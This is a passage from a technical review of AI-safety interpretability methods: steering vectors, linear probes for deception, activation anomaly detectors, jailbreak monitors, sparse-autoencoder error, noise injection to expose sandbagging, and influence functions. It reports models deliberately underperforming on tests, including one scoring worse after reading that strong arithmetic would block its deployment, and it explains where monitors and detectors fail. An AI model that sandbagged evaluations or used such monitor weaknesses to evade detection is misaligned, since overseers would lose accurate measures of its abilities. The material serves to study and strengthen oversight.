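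The two results are compatible because Braun's predictors work for whole datasets, while Gao and colleagues studied individual inputs. A developer might be able to pick behaviours that steer well on average and still be unable to tell which inputs steering will fail on. This seriously limits steering as a safeguard, because an attacker can keep trying inputs until one gets through.

### Increasing the strength

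*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives how token probabilities change as the multiple grows, starting with a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and in which every token belongs to exactly one concept. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z in the texts with the concept, minus its average in the texts without it. Steering by a multiple λ adds λM(z) to the token's logit, up to a constant shared by all tokens, so the new probability is proportional to p(z)·exp(λM(z)), where p(z) is the original probability.

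Here is a made-up example with three tokens, in which the target concept is joy:

| Multiple | "ecstatic" (M = 2) | "happy" (M = 1) | "the" (M = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The probability of "happy" rises and then falls as the multiple increases. A token's probability rises only while its M is above the average M of the model's output, and that average rises with the multiple. The combined probability of the two joyful words keeps rising along an S-shaped curve, from 0.20 to 0.71 to 0.98, but one word eventually dominates the output.

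Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. A perfectly trained model has the lowest possible loss before steering, so any change in its predictions can only raise the loss. In theory, the increase is proportional to λ² when λ is near zero, so halving a small λ cuts the increase to a quarter, which is a reason to steer gently.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven language models. For 12 concepts, including evil, joy and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), another model judged whether the steered answers expressed the concept. The curves were mostly S-shaped, except where steering made the model produce mainly punctuation. Steering in either direction raised every model's loss on a million tokens of web text. At extreme strengths the output no longer depended on the prompt, because the layers rescale their inputs to a standard size,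 which leaves almost nothing of the original input when the added vector is large enough.

So the effect grows steadily only within a limited range, and the best multiple varies with the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the multiple at which the output breaks down, then choosing a smaller one that expresses the concept well without raising the loss beyond a fixed limit.

### Adding several vectors at once

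A developer who wants a model to be both honest and polite could try adding a vector for each trait. This works cleanly only if the vectors are perpendicular and of similar size. *ORBIT* (2026) measured the angles between vectors for different tones in one layer of a model. "Concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, and "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of −0.45, adding both moves the activation only 55% as far in each direction as adding one alone. If the cosine is 0.46, adding both moves the activation 146% as far. Vectors for different traits also vary in length, so a long one can dominate the sum.

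*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested four methods of combining up to four writing-style vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Two methods averaged the vectors in different ways, a third made them perpendicular before adding them, and the fourth applied each one at a different layer. With all four methods, the traits became much weaker as the number of vectors grew. Averaging dilutes each vector, which could explain part of the loss with the first two methods but not with the others. Making the vectors perpendicular removes their overlap at the layer where they are added, but later layers can still mix their effects.

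### Detecting a behaviour without controlling it

Steering along a probe's direction may fail to control a behaviour even when the probe detects it perfectly. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it 50 questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly, but the model still made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about fictional things.

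The difference between the mean activations of the two groups also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less and invent more. Adding a second detection direction, built from the output weights of cautious words such as "Unfortunately", reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. This second direction was about 83 degrees from a refusal direction built from words such as "cannot". Removing the second detection direction from the activation left the model's next-word prediction for "Norlandia" almost unchanged, so the model barely used this information to make that prediction.

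For output format, the same vector worked for both detection and steering. When asked for JSON, a standard data format, the model always wrapped it in the markers that display text as code. Galeone and colleagues built the vector by subtracting the marker's output weights from those for an opening brace. It distinguished JSON with the markers from JSON without them, and adding enough of it removed the markers without spoiling the answers. The change was abrupt, with markers in every answer when the vector was multiplied by less than 2.5 and in none when it was multiplied by more than 3.5.

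The researchers then tilted the cautious-word direction by 15 degrees towards refusal. On new questions with obviously invented names, refusals rose from 40% to 73%. On questions with plausible but false details, they rose from 13% to 60%, with one wrongful refusal among 55 real questions. The choice of 15 degrees is probably not special, since every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave refusal rates between 80% and 90% in a trial with 20 fictional items.

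The angle between the detection and control directions also doesn't predict whether steering will work. The two detection directions were almost perpendicular, though both detected fictional things nearly perfectly. In Llama-3.2-1B, the cautious-word direction was also nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, but the model refused every question about fictional things without any steering. The only reliable test is to steer the model and see what it does. All of these models are small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the largest resisted the same intervention.

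Even when steering works, the vector might not represent the concept it is named after. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, ICML 2026) tested this for 950 concepts, using four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. It used a sparse autoencoder to break each steering vector into features, then checked whether the feature for the named concept was among the top 20. This happened at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. The vectors that did line up with autoencoder features mostly matched ones for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained directly to change the output had the largest effects on behaviour, although they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

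Part of the mismatch may come from the autoencoder, which can miss concepts or split them into pieces. But the result still gives reason to doubt that a vector's label describes what the vector changes. A vector called "honesty" that makes answers more honest in a test might work by changing their format or tone, and would then fail wherever that change doesn't make answers more honest.

### Where steering works

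Many traits respond well to steering. Subbiah and colleagues tested 36 style traits in two models. For each trait, they chose the layer and the multiple of the vector that worked best while keeping the text coherent. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal and informal tone, rhetorical questions and capital letters were among the most steerable in both models. These are common habits of language models, and most affect a whole text. Rhyme, screenplay format and the third person were among the least steerable.

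Success also depended on the task. Subbiah and colleagues built the vectors from short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, and then used them for summaries and emails. Many traits, including second-person narration, were weaker in these tasks than in answers to the questions, but the style of a tweet was stronger. A test on the original kind of question is therefore a poor guide to how strong the effect will be on other tasks.

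A behaviour may still be steerable even if one vector fails to steer it. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts seemed impossible to steer but became steerable after slight changes to the tokens and layers used to extract the vectors. This weakens Braun's conclusion, because Braun varied the training texts but normally steered at layer 13, and some of the 36 datasets might do better at another layer. But if vectors need such careful tuning, they are harder to trust in settings where nobody has tested them.

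*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) tests a way to predict whether steering will work. It measures how closely the distances between a model's representations of sentences match the sentences' labels, such as positive or negative. Across 35 to 69 models, this match correlated with steerability at 0.89 to 0.97. But these models turn sentences into vectors and do not write text, and the paper tested steering by shifting those vectors along a classifier's own direction and measuring how much the classifier's accuracy fell. The result does not show that the method can predict whether a chatbot will become more honest.

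### Side effects on safety

Even a vector that reliably produces the intended behaviour may have side effects. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) measured how steering affects resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's refusals. Steering with a sycophancy vector raised the average success rate of seven attacks by 10.6 percentage points. The researchers also identified a component of each steering vector that weakens safety. The components for three behaviours pointed in partly similar directions, with cosine similarities from 0.24 to 0.84 across three models. Removing their average direction reduced the increase in attack success to 4.7 points and kept the intended effect. Engineers can reduce this side effect, but only if they measure it.

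A more ambitious plan is to find the part of a model responsible for safety and protect it while changing everything else. This would require safety to have its own subspace, a set of directions that other abilities don't use. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025; published at ICLR 2026).

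Most of their tests concerned the models' weights. They compared each model's weights before and after alignment training, which teaches it to be helpful and refuse harmful requests, and ranked directions by how much the weights had changed along them. Then they trained the aligned model further, on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of the new change along the top-ranked directions. If those directions were specific to safety, they should matter for harmful behaviour but not for maths.

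The alignment directions mattered for both maths performance and harmfulness. In Llama-2 7B, keeping the top half of the directions preserved about 60% of the gain in maths and 52% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with about 50% and 25% for an equal number of random directions. The alignment directions therefore affected harmfulness more than maths in this model, but they did not affect harmfulness alone. When Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of maths and harmful examples and removed the top-ranked directions, both harmfulness and maths performance fell.

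They also compared activations for maths prompts with activations for two sets of harmful prompts. The main directions of variation in the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those in the maths prompts. This test is less conclusive, because a single direction could control refusal without being one of the main directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist, and say their findings are compatible with steering's success. They dispute the further claim that these directions belong to a stable subspace specific to safety. A direction that controls refusal in one version of a model may also affect other abilities, and may stop working after further training. A developer who relies on a steering vector should therefore retest its effectiveness and side effects whenever the model's weights change.

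## Gaussian noise in probes and anomaly detectors

The standard way to choose a linear probe's direction assumes that activations are Gaussian. A common kind of anomaly detector, which flags activations unlike those of ordinary inputs, uses the same assumption to set its threshold. The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder is easy to mistake for Gaussian noise, and one test for hidden abilities adds Gaussian noise to a model's weights.

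### The best direction for a probe

Suppose a probe has to separate deceptive texts from honest ones using a single coordinate of the activation, x. Within each class x is Gaussian, with mean μ₁ for deceptive texts and μ₀ for honest ones, and both classes have the same variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation). The height of a Gaussian curve at x is proportional to exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²). Dividing the deceptive curve by the honest one and taking the logarithm gives

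[(x − μ₀)² − (x − μ₁)²] / 2σ² = x(μ₁ − μ₀)/σ² + constant

The x² terms cancel because the variances are equal, which leaves a linear function of x. Adding a constant for how common deception is turns this into the log-odds that the text is deceptive. With several uncorrelated coordinates the contributions add up, so the weight of each coordinate is its mean difference divided by its variance. If the coordinates are correlated, the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ takes the place of the division:

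log-odds = w·x + constant, where w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Statisticians call this direction the Fisher discriminant. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score, linear or nonlinear, separates them better.

A simpler probe uses the mean difference μ₁ − μ₀ itself, which is also the usual steering vector. The two directions coincide if the activations spread equally in all directions, or if the mean difference happens to lie along one of the main axes of the spread. Otherwise the mean difference gives noisy coordinates too much weight. For example, suppose the mean difference is (1, 1) and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 0.25:

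| Probe | Direction | Gap between class averages | Standard deviation within a class | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance-corrected | (0.25, 4) | 4.25 | 2.06 | 0.93 |
| Mean difference | (1, 1) | 2 | 2.06 | 0.75 |
| Second coordinate only | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 |

The AUC is the probability that a random deceptive text scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Gaussian scores, it depends only on the gap between the two mean scores divided by the standard deviation. Here the mean-difference probe does much worse than one that ignores the first coordinate.

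The discriminant can also be justified without assuming Gaussian classes, because of all linear scores, it has the largest gap between the class averages relative to the spread within the classes. If the classes aren't Gaussian, another score may be more accurate, but a developer can still measure the probe's accuracy directly.

### Correcting for covariance in real models

In a model with 4,096 coordinates per activation, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer examples than coordinates, the sample doesn't vary in some directions, so the estimated variance there is zero and the matrix has no inverse. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) avoids this by adding a number λ to the variance in every direction before inverting the matrix. A small λ keeps most of the correction, while a very large one reduces the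 method to the plain mean difference. In the example above, setting λ to the average variance, 2.125, gives an AUC of 0.86. The right size depends on the model, since the average variance was about 0.01 in the paper's Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in its Gemma model.

Many probes use logistic regression, which fits linear log-odds directly without estimating a covariance. It finds the same direction as the discriminant when it has plenty of data from Gaussian classes, but with few examples it can instead find the direction that leaves the widest margin between the two classes.

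Correcting for covariance can make a large difference. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions about format and style, one from the developer and one from the user, and tried to predict from its activations which one it would follow. At the best layer for each method, the mean difference reached 81% accuracy, logistic regression 92%, and the covariance-corrected direction 97%. A classifier that used only the type of conflict and the wording of the instructions reached 80%, so the plain mean difference added almost nothing. Someone who tried only that probe might have concluded that the model had no internal signal.

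The mean difference and the corrected direction were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.02. In a steering test on four of the conflicts, adding the corrected direction raised compliance with the developer from 13% to only 16% and caused refusals and repetition. Adding the average of four logistic probes, one for each conflict, raised compliance to 53%.

Sadeghi and Becker found the same difference between reading and steering in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tested directions ranging from the discriminant to the mean difference, scaled to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The toy example suggests why. Adding (1, 1) moves the average honest activation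 onto the average deceptive one. Adding the probe direction (0.25, 4) moves the second coordinate by eight standard deviations, into a region where the model's activations almost never fall.

### Classes with different spreads

If the two classes have different covariances, the x² terms no longer cancel, so the log-odds are quadratic and the best boundary between the classes is curved. In an extreme case, one coordinate has mean 0 in both classes but a standard deviation of 1 for honest texts and 3 for deceptive ones. A linear probe on that coordinate does no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5, while scoring texts by their distance from 0 gives an AUC of 0.80. The second-order probes that Oldfield and colleagues tested could learn this kind of boundary.

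This matters when a developer tries to remove a concept from a model and uses a linear probe to check that it is gone. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found, in experiments with image models, that two standard methods of erasing a concept can leave information about it in the covariance. A quadratic probe then recovers the concept even though a linear probe finds nothing. Passing the linear check therefore doesn't show that the concept is gone, and the model's later layers might use the remaining information because they are not linear.

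Some monitors allow for unequal covariances. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits one Gaussian to activations from 8,000 benign instructions and another to activations from 10,000 malicious ones, each with its own covariance. While the model writes its answer, the monitor tracks whether the activations are moving away from the benign Gaussian and towards the malicious one. Jailbreak prompts often look benign at first, but the activations drift towards the malicious Gaussian as the model begins to produce harmful details.

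The monitor smooths its score over several tokens. If the smoothed score stays high for three steps in a row, the monitor pauses the answer and a language model judges the text. Across 12 kinds of jailbreak and four models, the system stopped 95% of attacks on average, with false alarms on fewer than 1.5% of benign requests. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show that the activations are Gaussian. The language model can correct false alarms, but it can't catch attacks that the Gaussian score misses, because it runs only after the monitor pauses an answer.

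### Anomaly detectors and their thresholds

All these methods need examples of the bad behaviour. An anomaly detector needs only examples of normal behaviour, which is useful if nobody knows what form the bad behaviour will take. The usual score is the Mahalanobis distance D, given by

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the normal activations. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, D² is found by measuring each coordinate's distance from its mean in standard deviations, squaring these distances and adding them up. With the variances of 4 and 0.25 from before and a mean of (0, 0), the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far away on a ruler, but D is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. This score was originally popular for image classifiers, where *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*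 (2025) describes a version with one mean for each class and a shared covariance. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses a single Gaussian, fitted to a language model's activations on safe inputs, as a baseline.

For Gaussian activations with d coordinates, D² follows the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of d squared standard Gaussians. To get a false-alarm rate of α, an engineer can set the threshold at the value that a chi-square variable exceeds with probability α. The signal-processing paper *Wavelet-Packet-based Noise Signatures With Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Prediction* (2025) uses this rule. With two coordinates and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold for D² is 13.8, so the point (0, 2), with a D² of 16, sets off the alarm.

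The rule relies on the tails of the distribution. The table shows how much normal data falls beyond various distances from the mean, in either direction. It compares a Gaussian with a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, scaled to have the same variance:

| Threshold in standard deviations | Gaussian | Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
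| 3 | 0.27% | 1.4% |
| 6 | 0.0000002% | 0.19% |

With an alarm threshold of 2 standard deviations, the heavy-tailed data triggers slightly fewer alarms than the Gaussian formula predicts. At 3 standard deviations it triggers five times as many as predicted, and at 6 it triggers about a million times as many.

Staff will notice the extra alarms, and the engineer can bring the false-alarm rate on the Student-t data back to 0.27% by raising the threshold from 3 standard deviations to about 5.3. But the detector will then miss an anomaly at 4 or 5 standard deviations.

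With thousands of coordinates, the chi-square threshold can fail even if each coordinate looks Gaussian on its own. For 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates, D² averages 4,096 and exceeds a threshold of 4,380 for about one input in a thousand. If some harmless kind of text produces activations that lie 5% farther from the mean in every coordinate, their D² averages about 4,516, and the detector flags roughly nine in ten of them.

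A detector is also much less sensitive when the direction of the anomaly isn't known in advance. If an anomaly shifts the mean and leaves the covariance unchanged, the chance of detecting it depends only on the size of the shift, measured as a Mahalanobis distance. With 4,096 coordinates and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the shift must be about 17 standard deviations for an even chance of detection. A probe along the right direction would need a shift of only about 3.1.

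Engineers can avoid the chi-square formula by setting the threshold from the scores of normal examples. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) does this in a detector for problems such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The detector scores how much the activation changes from each layer to the next, because the layers where a backdoor shows up differ between models. Within each layer, it uses the variance of each coordinate but ignores correlations. This avoids estimating millions of covariances, but the detector can miss unusual combinations of values. For example, if two coordinates with a variance of 1 have a correlation of 0.9, the point (2, −2) is much more unusual than (2, 2). Their full Mahalanobis distances are 8.9 and 2.1, but if the correlation is ignored, both distances are 2.8.

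Calibrating a detector on normal examples gives the right false-alarm rate for similar inputs, whatever the shape of the distribution, but it doesn't make the detector better at separating bad behaviour from good.

### How Gaussian are real activations?

Researchers have reported both Gaussian and strongly non-Gaussian activations, partly because they measured different things. *Expected Attention* (2025) found that activations entering certain parts of a layer mostly have a single peak and are roughly Gaussian, apart from a few extreme outliers. *RDQ* (2026) reports that 27 of the 32 layers in LLaMA-3-8B failed a standard test for a Gaussian shape, including one with two peaks, although it lists six layers as passing rather than five. These findings are compatible, because a statistical test with enough data will detect even a slight departure from a Gaussian. A detector with a high threshold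 depends on the outliers, so knowing that activations are roughly Gaussian does little to predict its false-alarm rate.

A more informative measure is excess kurtosis, which rises with the weight of the tails and is 0 for a Gaussian. In the first block of a small experimental model, *Sliding Networks* (2026) found values between 29 and 79 for the numbers entering a non-linear step, but about −0.1 for the block's output. The same block can therefore look Gaussian or not, depending on where it is measured. These values also describe how the coordinates vary within one activation, whereas a probe or detector depends on how activations vary between inputs. The coordinates of a single activation could be Gaussian even if the distribution of activations across inputs were not.

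*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) offers an explanation for heavy tails. A layer computes weighted sums of many numbers, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian. For example, if 100 independent numbers have the same spread and the same excess kurtosis, the excess kurtosis of their sum is one hundredth of that of each number. But most language models copy each layer's input forward and add the layer's output to it, which preserves outliers from earlier layers.

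The evidence most relevant to detectors comes from image models. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) compared models in which the Mahalanobis distance detects unfamiliar images well with models in which it does badly. In one model where it worked very well, the lengths of the activations were distributed roughly as they would be under a Gaussian. In several where it failed, both the lengths and the values along individual directions had much heavier tails. The paper proposes scaling every activation to the same length before estimating the means and covariance. This would also remove false alarms like the ones in the 5% example, if the change in scale affects the whole activation. But it discards the length, and an unusual length might itself be a sign of trouble.

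### Detectors on "quirky" models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether anomaly detectors can detect when a language model stops answering honestly. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others. They trained the detectors on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested them on harder questions with unseen names from both groups.

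The Mahalanobis distance of the activations had an average AUC of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. Both are well above chance, but 0.74 is weak for a monitor. If the scores of normal and faulty answers were Gaussian with the same spread, a threshold that flagged 1% of normal answers would catch only about 8% of faulty ones.

The averages don't show how much the results varied between tasks. Llama's AUC, averaged over all the detectors, was 0.97 on squaring numbers and 0.93 on addition, but 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging sentiment. Llama had learned the faulty behaviour on the last two tasks, so its absence doesn't explain the low scores. On the population task, Mistral's AUC was much higher, at 0.91. No detector worked for every model and task.

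Non-Gaussian activations are probably not the main reason the Mahalanobis distance sometimes fails. Johnston and colleagues also tried the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the region around an activation is with the regions around its neighbours and assumes no particular distribution. Its average AUC was 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama, only slightly better than that of the Mahalanobis distance. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same ones. Both usually did well where the normal and faulty activations were far apart and badly where they overlapped. When they overlap, describing the normal activations more accurately cannot help much.

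An anomaly detector responds to anything new, whether or not the model is misbehaving, so it can also succeed for the wrong reason. In an earlier version of the test, all the normal prompts contained the name Alice and all the faulty ones contained the name Bob, so a detector could do well by recognising a new name. When the test used more names, the Mahalanobis detector did worse or no better on every task except one. In another task, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy training questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard test questions, so even the normal test cases were unusual.

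Detectors that also had access to unlabelled test data did better. The best one reached 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. Such detectors could help a developer clean up past data, but not catch bad behaviour the first time it happens.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders do not reconstruct activations perfectly. If the error were random noise, a developer could ignore it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested whether the error is random by trying to predict it from the activation with a linear formula. The tests used hundreds of autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, with formulas fitted on 150,000 activations and checked on another 97,000.

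The formulas explained 70–95% of the variation in the remainder's squared length and, depending on the autoencoder, 15–72% of the variation in the remainder itself.

The lengths of the autoencoders' errors were highly predictable with a linear formula, which is the stronger evidence against noise. If an activation were a sum of concepts plus Gaussian noise, and the autoencoder recovered the concepts perfectly, the error would be pure noise. A linear formula could still predict some of that noise, because it is part of the activation. But it could not predict the noise's length, because a long noise vector is just as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and the contributions of opposite vectors to a linear prediction cancel out. The predictable lengths mean that the autoencoders do systematically worse on some inputs than on others. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the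 same tokens as smaller ones.

Part of the remainder probably consists of concepts that the dictionary has not learned yet. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that autoencoders trained only on clinical text left a smaller remainder on such text than general-purpose ones did, and that less of it was linearly predictable. But a larger dictionary may not remove the rest. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined, as the dictionary grew, the part that a linear formula could not predict stayed about the same size. When they trained new autoencoders on this part, the reconstructions were worse and the features harder to interpret. Replacing activations with their reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss, and the linearly predictable and unpredictable parts of the remainder both contributed in proportion to their size.

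Nobody knows exactly what the non-linear part contains. It could include curved representations, such as the weekday circle, or errors the autoencoder makes when choosing its directions. Results are also hard to compare because researchers use "dark matter" for several different quantities, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Some measure the share of the activation that is missing, and others measure how much of the model's computation passes through the missing part.

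A monitor that reads only the dictionary entries would miss a harmful intention represented in the remainder, however good its statistics on the entries are.

### Adding noise to expose hidden abilities

A dangerous model could look harmless by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposed exposing such models by adding Gaussian noise to their weights. Noise should rarely improve the performance of a model that is already doing its best, but if a model is sandbagging, the noise might disrupt whatever makes it hold back before destroying the ability itself.

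Researchers choose to add Gaussian noise, as in the robustness certificates mentioned earlier, so the assumption that the noise is Gaussian cannot fail. The questionable assumption is that noise disrupts a model's deliberate underperformance more easily than it disrupts the ability being hidden.

Tice and colleagues tried about 100 noise levels with five random draws each, and divided the best accuracy with noise by the accuracy without it. A ratio of 1 means noise never helped. When they told Mistral 7B to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, the ratio was 2.48, compared with 1.05 when they told it to do well. For Llama 8B on the same questions, the ratios were much closer, at 1.18 and 1.07. Two models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password had ratios of 5.0 and 3.1. A simple classifier using only these ratios identified sandbagging (deliberate underperformance)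 with 96% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

They also tested Mistral Large without telling it to do badly. It read a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic, and got 67% of 30 maths problems right. Two noisy versions of the model got all 30 right, and their reasoning didn't mention the note.

Some of the ratios overstate how much knowledge the noise recovered. The highest was 10.3, for a Phi-3 model on school science questions. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the model must have scored below 10% without noise. Random guessing on four-option questions gives 25%, so the model was evidently choosing wrong answers deliberately. Any noise that made its answers random would have multiplied its score by at least 2.5 without recovering any knowledge. Taking the best of several hundred noisy trials also raises the ratio above 1 by chance, even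 for models that are not deliberately underperforming.

The method did much worse in a 2025 test by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and a blue team tried to find the sandbaggers. The red team had trained those two to imitate a real but weaker model. One, Cedar, did so on many tasks unless it saw a password, while the other, Oak, did so only on hacking challenges. The blue team classified one of the five models correctly, and two once it could also train them.

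The blue team did not use noise during the game. The researchers tried it afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging, so the conditions were easier than in a real audit. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 where it was not. The difference was significant (p = 0.018), but the ratios varied so much that the two groups overlapped heavily. If both groups were Gaussian with the reported spreads, the ratio would have an AUC of only about 0.66. By contrast, noise typically doubled the score of models that the researchers had simply told to do badly.

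Imitation may explain part of the difference. A model that imitates a weaker one makes believable mistakes but still scores above chance, so making it guess at random lowers its score. This can't be the whole explanation, because the password-locked models in the 2024 experiments also learned to imitate weaker models. The red team may have hidden the abilities more robustly, or its tasks may have been more sensitive to noise. Tice and colleagues had warned that the method might work less well on harder tasks.

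A large improvement under noise remains strong evidence of hidden ability, because the evaluator has seen the model succeed. A small improvement could be luck or mean that an honest model had not been doing its best. No improvement is weak evidence that nothing is hidden, so a developer could not rely on it alone in a safety case to show that a model is incapable of serious harm.

Training on a single correct demonstration worked better. It restored the full performance of both sandbaggers on the tasks where they held back, raising Oak's accuracy on the hacking challenges by 35 percentage points. But it sometimes also improved honest models, in one case by 10 points on difficult science questions. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using such training to remove possible sandbagging before a test, without first proving that the model is holding back.

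## Convexity and tracing behaviour to training data

When a model behaves badly, its developer may want to know which training documents are responsible. The direct test is to retrain the model without a document and compare the results, but doing this for each of millions of documents would take too much computation. An *influence function* uses the finished model to estimate how removing a document would change the results, without retraining. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) brought it to machine learning.

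The usual derivation assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. A developer who uses the method might claim that certain documents caused a behaviour, or that the model would not show the behaviour if those documents were removed from its training data.

### From a minimum to a formula

Suppose training has minimised J(θ), the average loss over N examples, where θ stands for all the parameters. At the minimum θ*, the loss has no slope in any direction, so its gradient ∇J(θ*), the list of slopes, is zero. To remove an example z gradually, subtract εL(z, θ) from the average, where L is the loss on a single example. When ε reaches 1/N, the example no longer counts. For each ε, the new minimum θ(ε) satisfies

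∇J(θ(ε)) − ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H·dθ/dε = ∇L(z, θ*), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. If H has an inverse, then

dθ/dε = H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

This says how fast the parameters move as the example disappears. To get the effect on a particular output q, called the query, multiply by 1/N and by the gradient of the loss on q:

change in query loss ≈ (1/N) · ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

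If the result is positive, removing the example would make the output less likely, so the example encouraged it.

The simplest case is an average. Suppose 100 numbers have an average of 5, and the loss on each number x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is then lowest at θ = 5, and its curvature is 1. One of the numbers is 15, and the gradient of its loss at θ = 5 is 5 − 15 = −10. The formula predicts that removing this number moves the minimum by −10/100, to 4.9. The true average of the other 99 numbers is about 4.899.

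### A nearly flat direction

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss has a curvature of 1 along each. The gradient is (1, 1) for the training example and (0, 1) for the query. The product in the formula, before dividing by N, is 1. If the curvature along the second parameter falls to 0.001, the product rises to 1,000. With 10,000 training examples, the predicted change in the query loss rises from 0.0001 to 0.1.

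A large score like this can be correct. In a nearly flat valley, a slight push moves the lowest point a long way, and *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) shows that changes along the flattest directions move the fitted parameters most. But the score depends almost entirely on one tiny curvature. A curvature of 0.002 would halve the score, −0.001 would reverse its sign, and 0 would leave it undefined. The formula also assumes that the curvature stays the same all the way to the new minimum, which is now a thousand times farther away along that axis.

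*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) found a similar imbalance in ResNet-18, an image classifier. The classifier's internal features varied over 100,000 times as much in some directions as in others, which inflated the worst-case sensitivity of a related attribution score about 10,000-fold. Using ordinary distances, the paper could not guarantee that any pair of training examples would keep its order after a small change to the data. When it measured changes relative to the features' covariance, as the Mahalanobis distance does, it could guarantee this for 68.7% of pairs. The second guarantee covers a different set of changes, because a change along a low-variance direction counts as larger.

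### What the derivation needs

Papers often state the assumption as convexity. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, assume that the average loss is strictly convex, so that it has a single minimum with positive curvature. Strict convexity doesn't guarantee positive curvature at the minimum, since x⁴ is strictly convex but has zero curvature there. Strong convexity guarantees it by keeping the curvature above some positive number everywhere.

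But the derivation needs only a zero gradient where training ended and an invertible Hessian there. A local minimum with positive curvature in every direction satisfies both conditions, whatever shape the loss has elsewhere. For example, the function (x² − 1)² is not convex, but its curvature at x = 1 is 8, so the formula works there.

Strong convexity matters because it ensures that the loss has only one valley. Without it, the formula describes how the minimum at x = 1 moves, but a new training run might end in the other valley, at x = −1. A good local minimum therefore supports predictions about adjusting the finished model, but predictions about training from scratch also require the new run to end in the same valley. Some robustness certificates avoid such problems by replacing the network with a convex bound, but an influence function must use the network's actual loss.

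### Why large networks do not qualify

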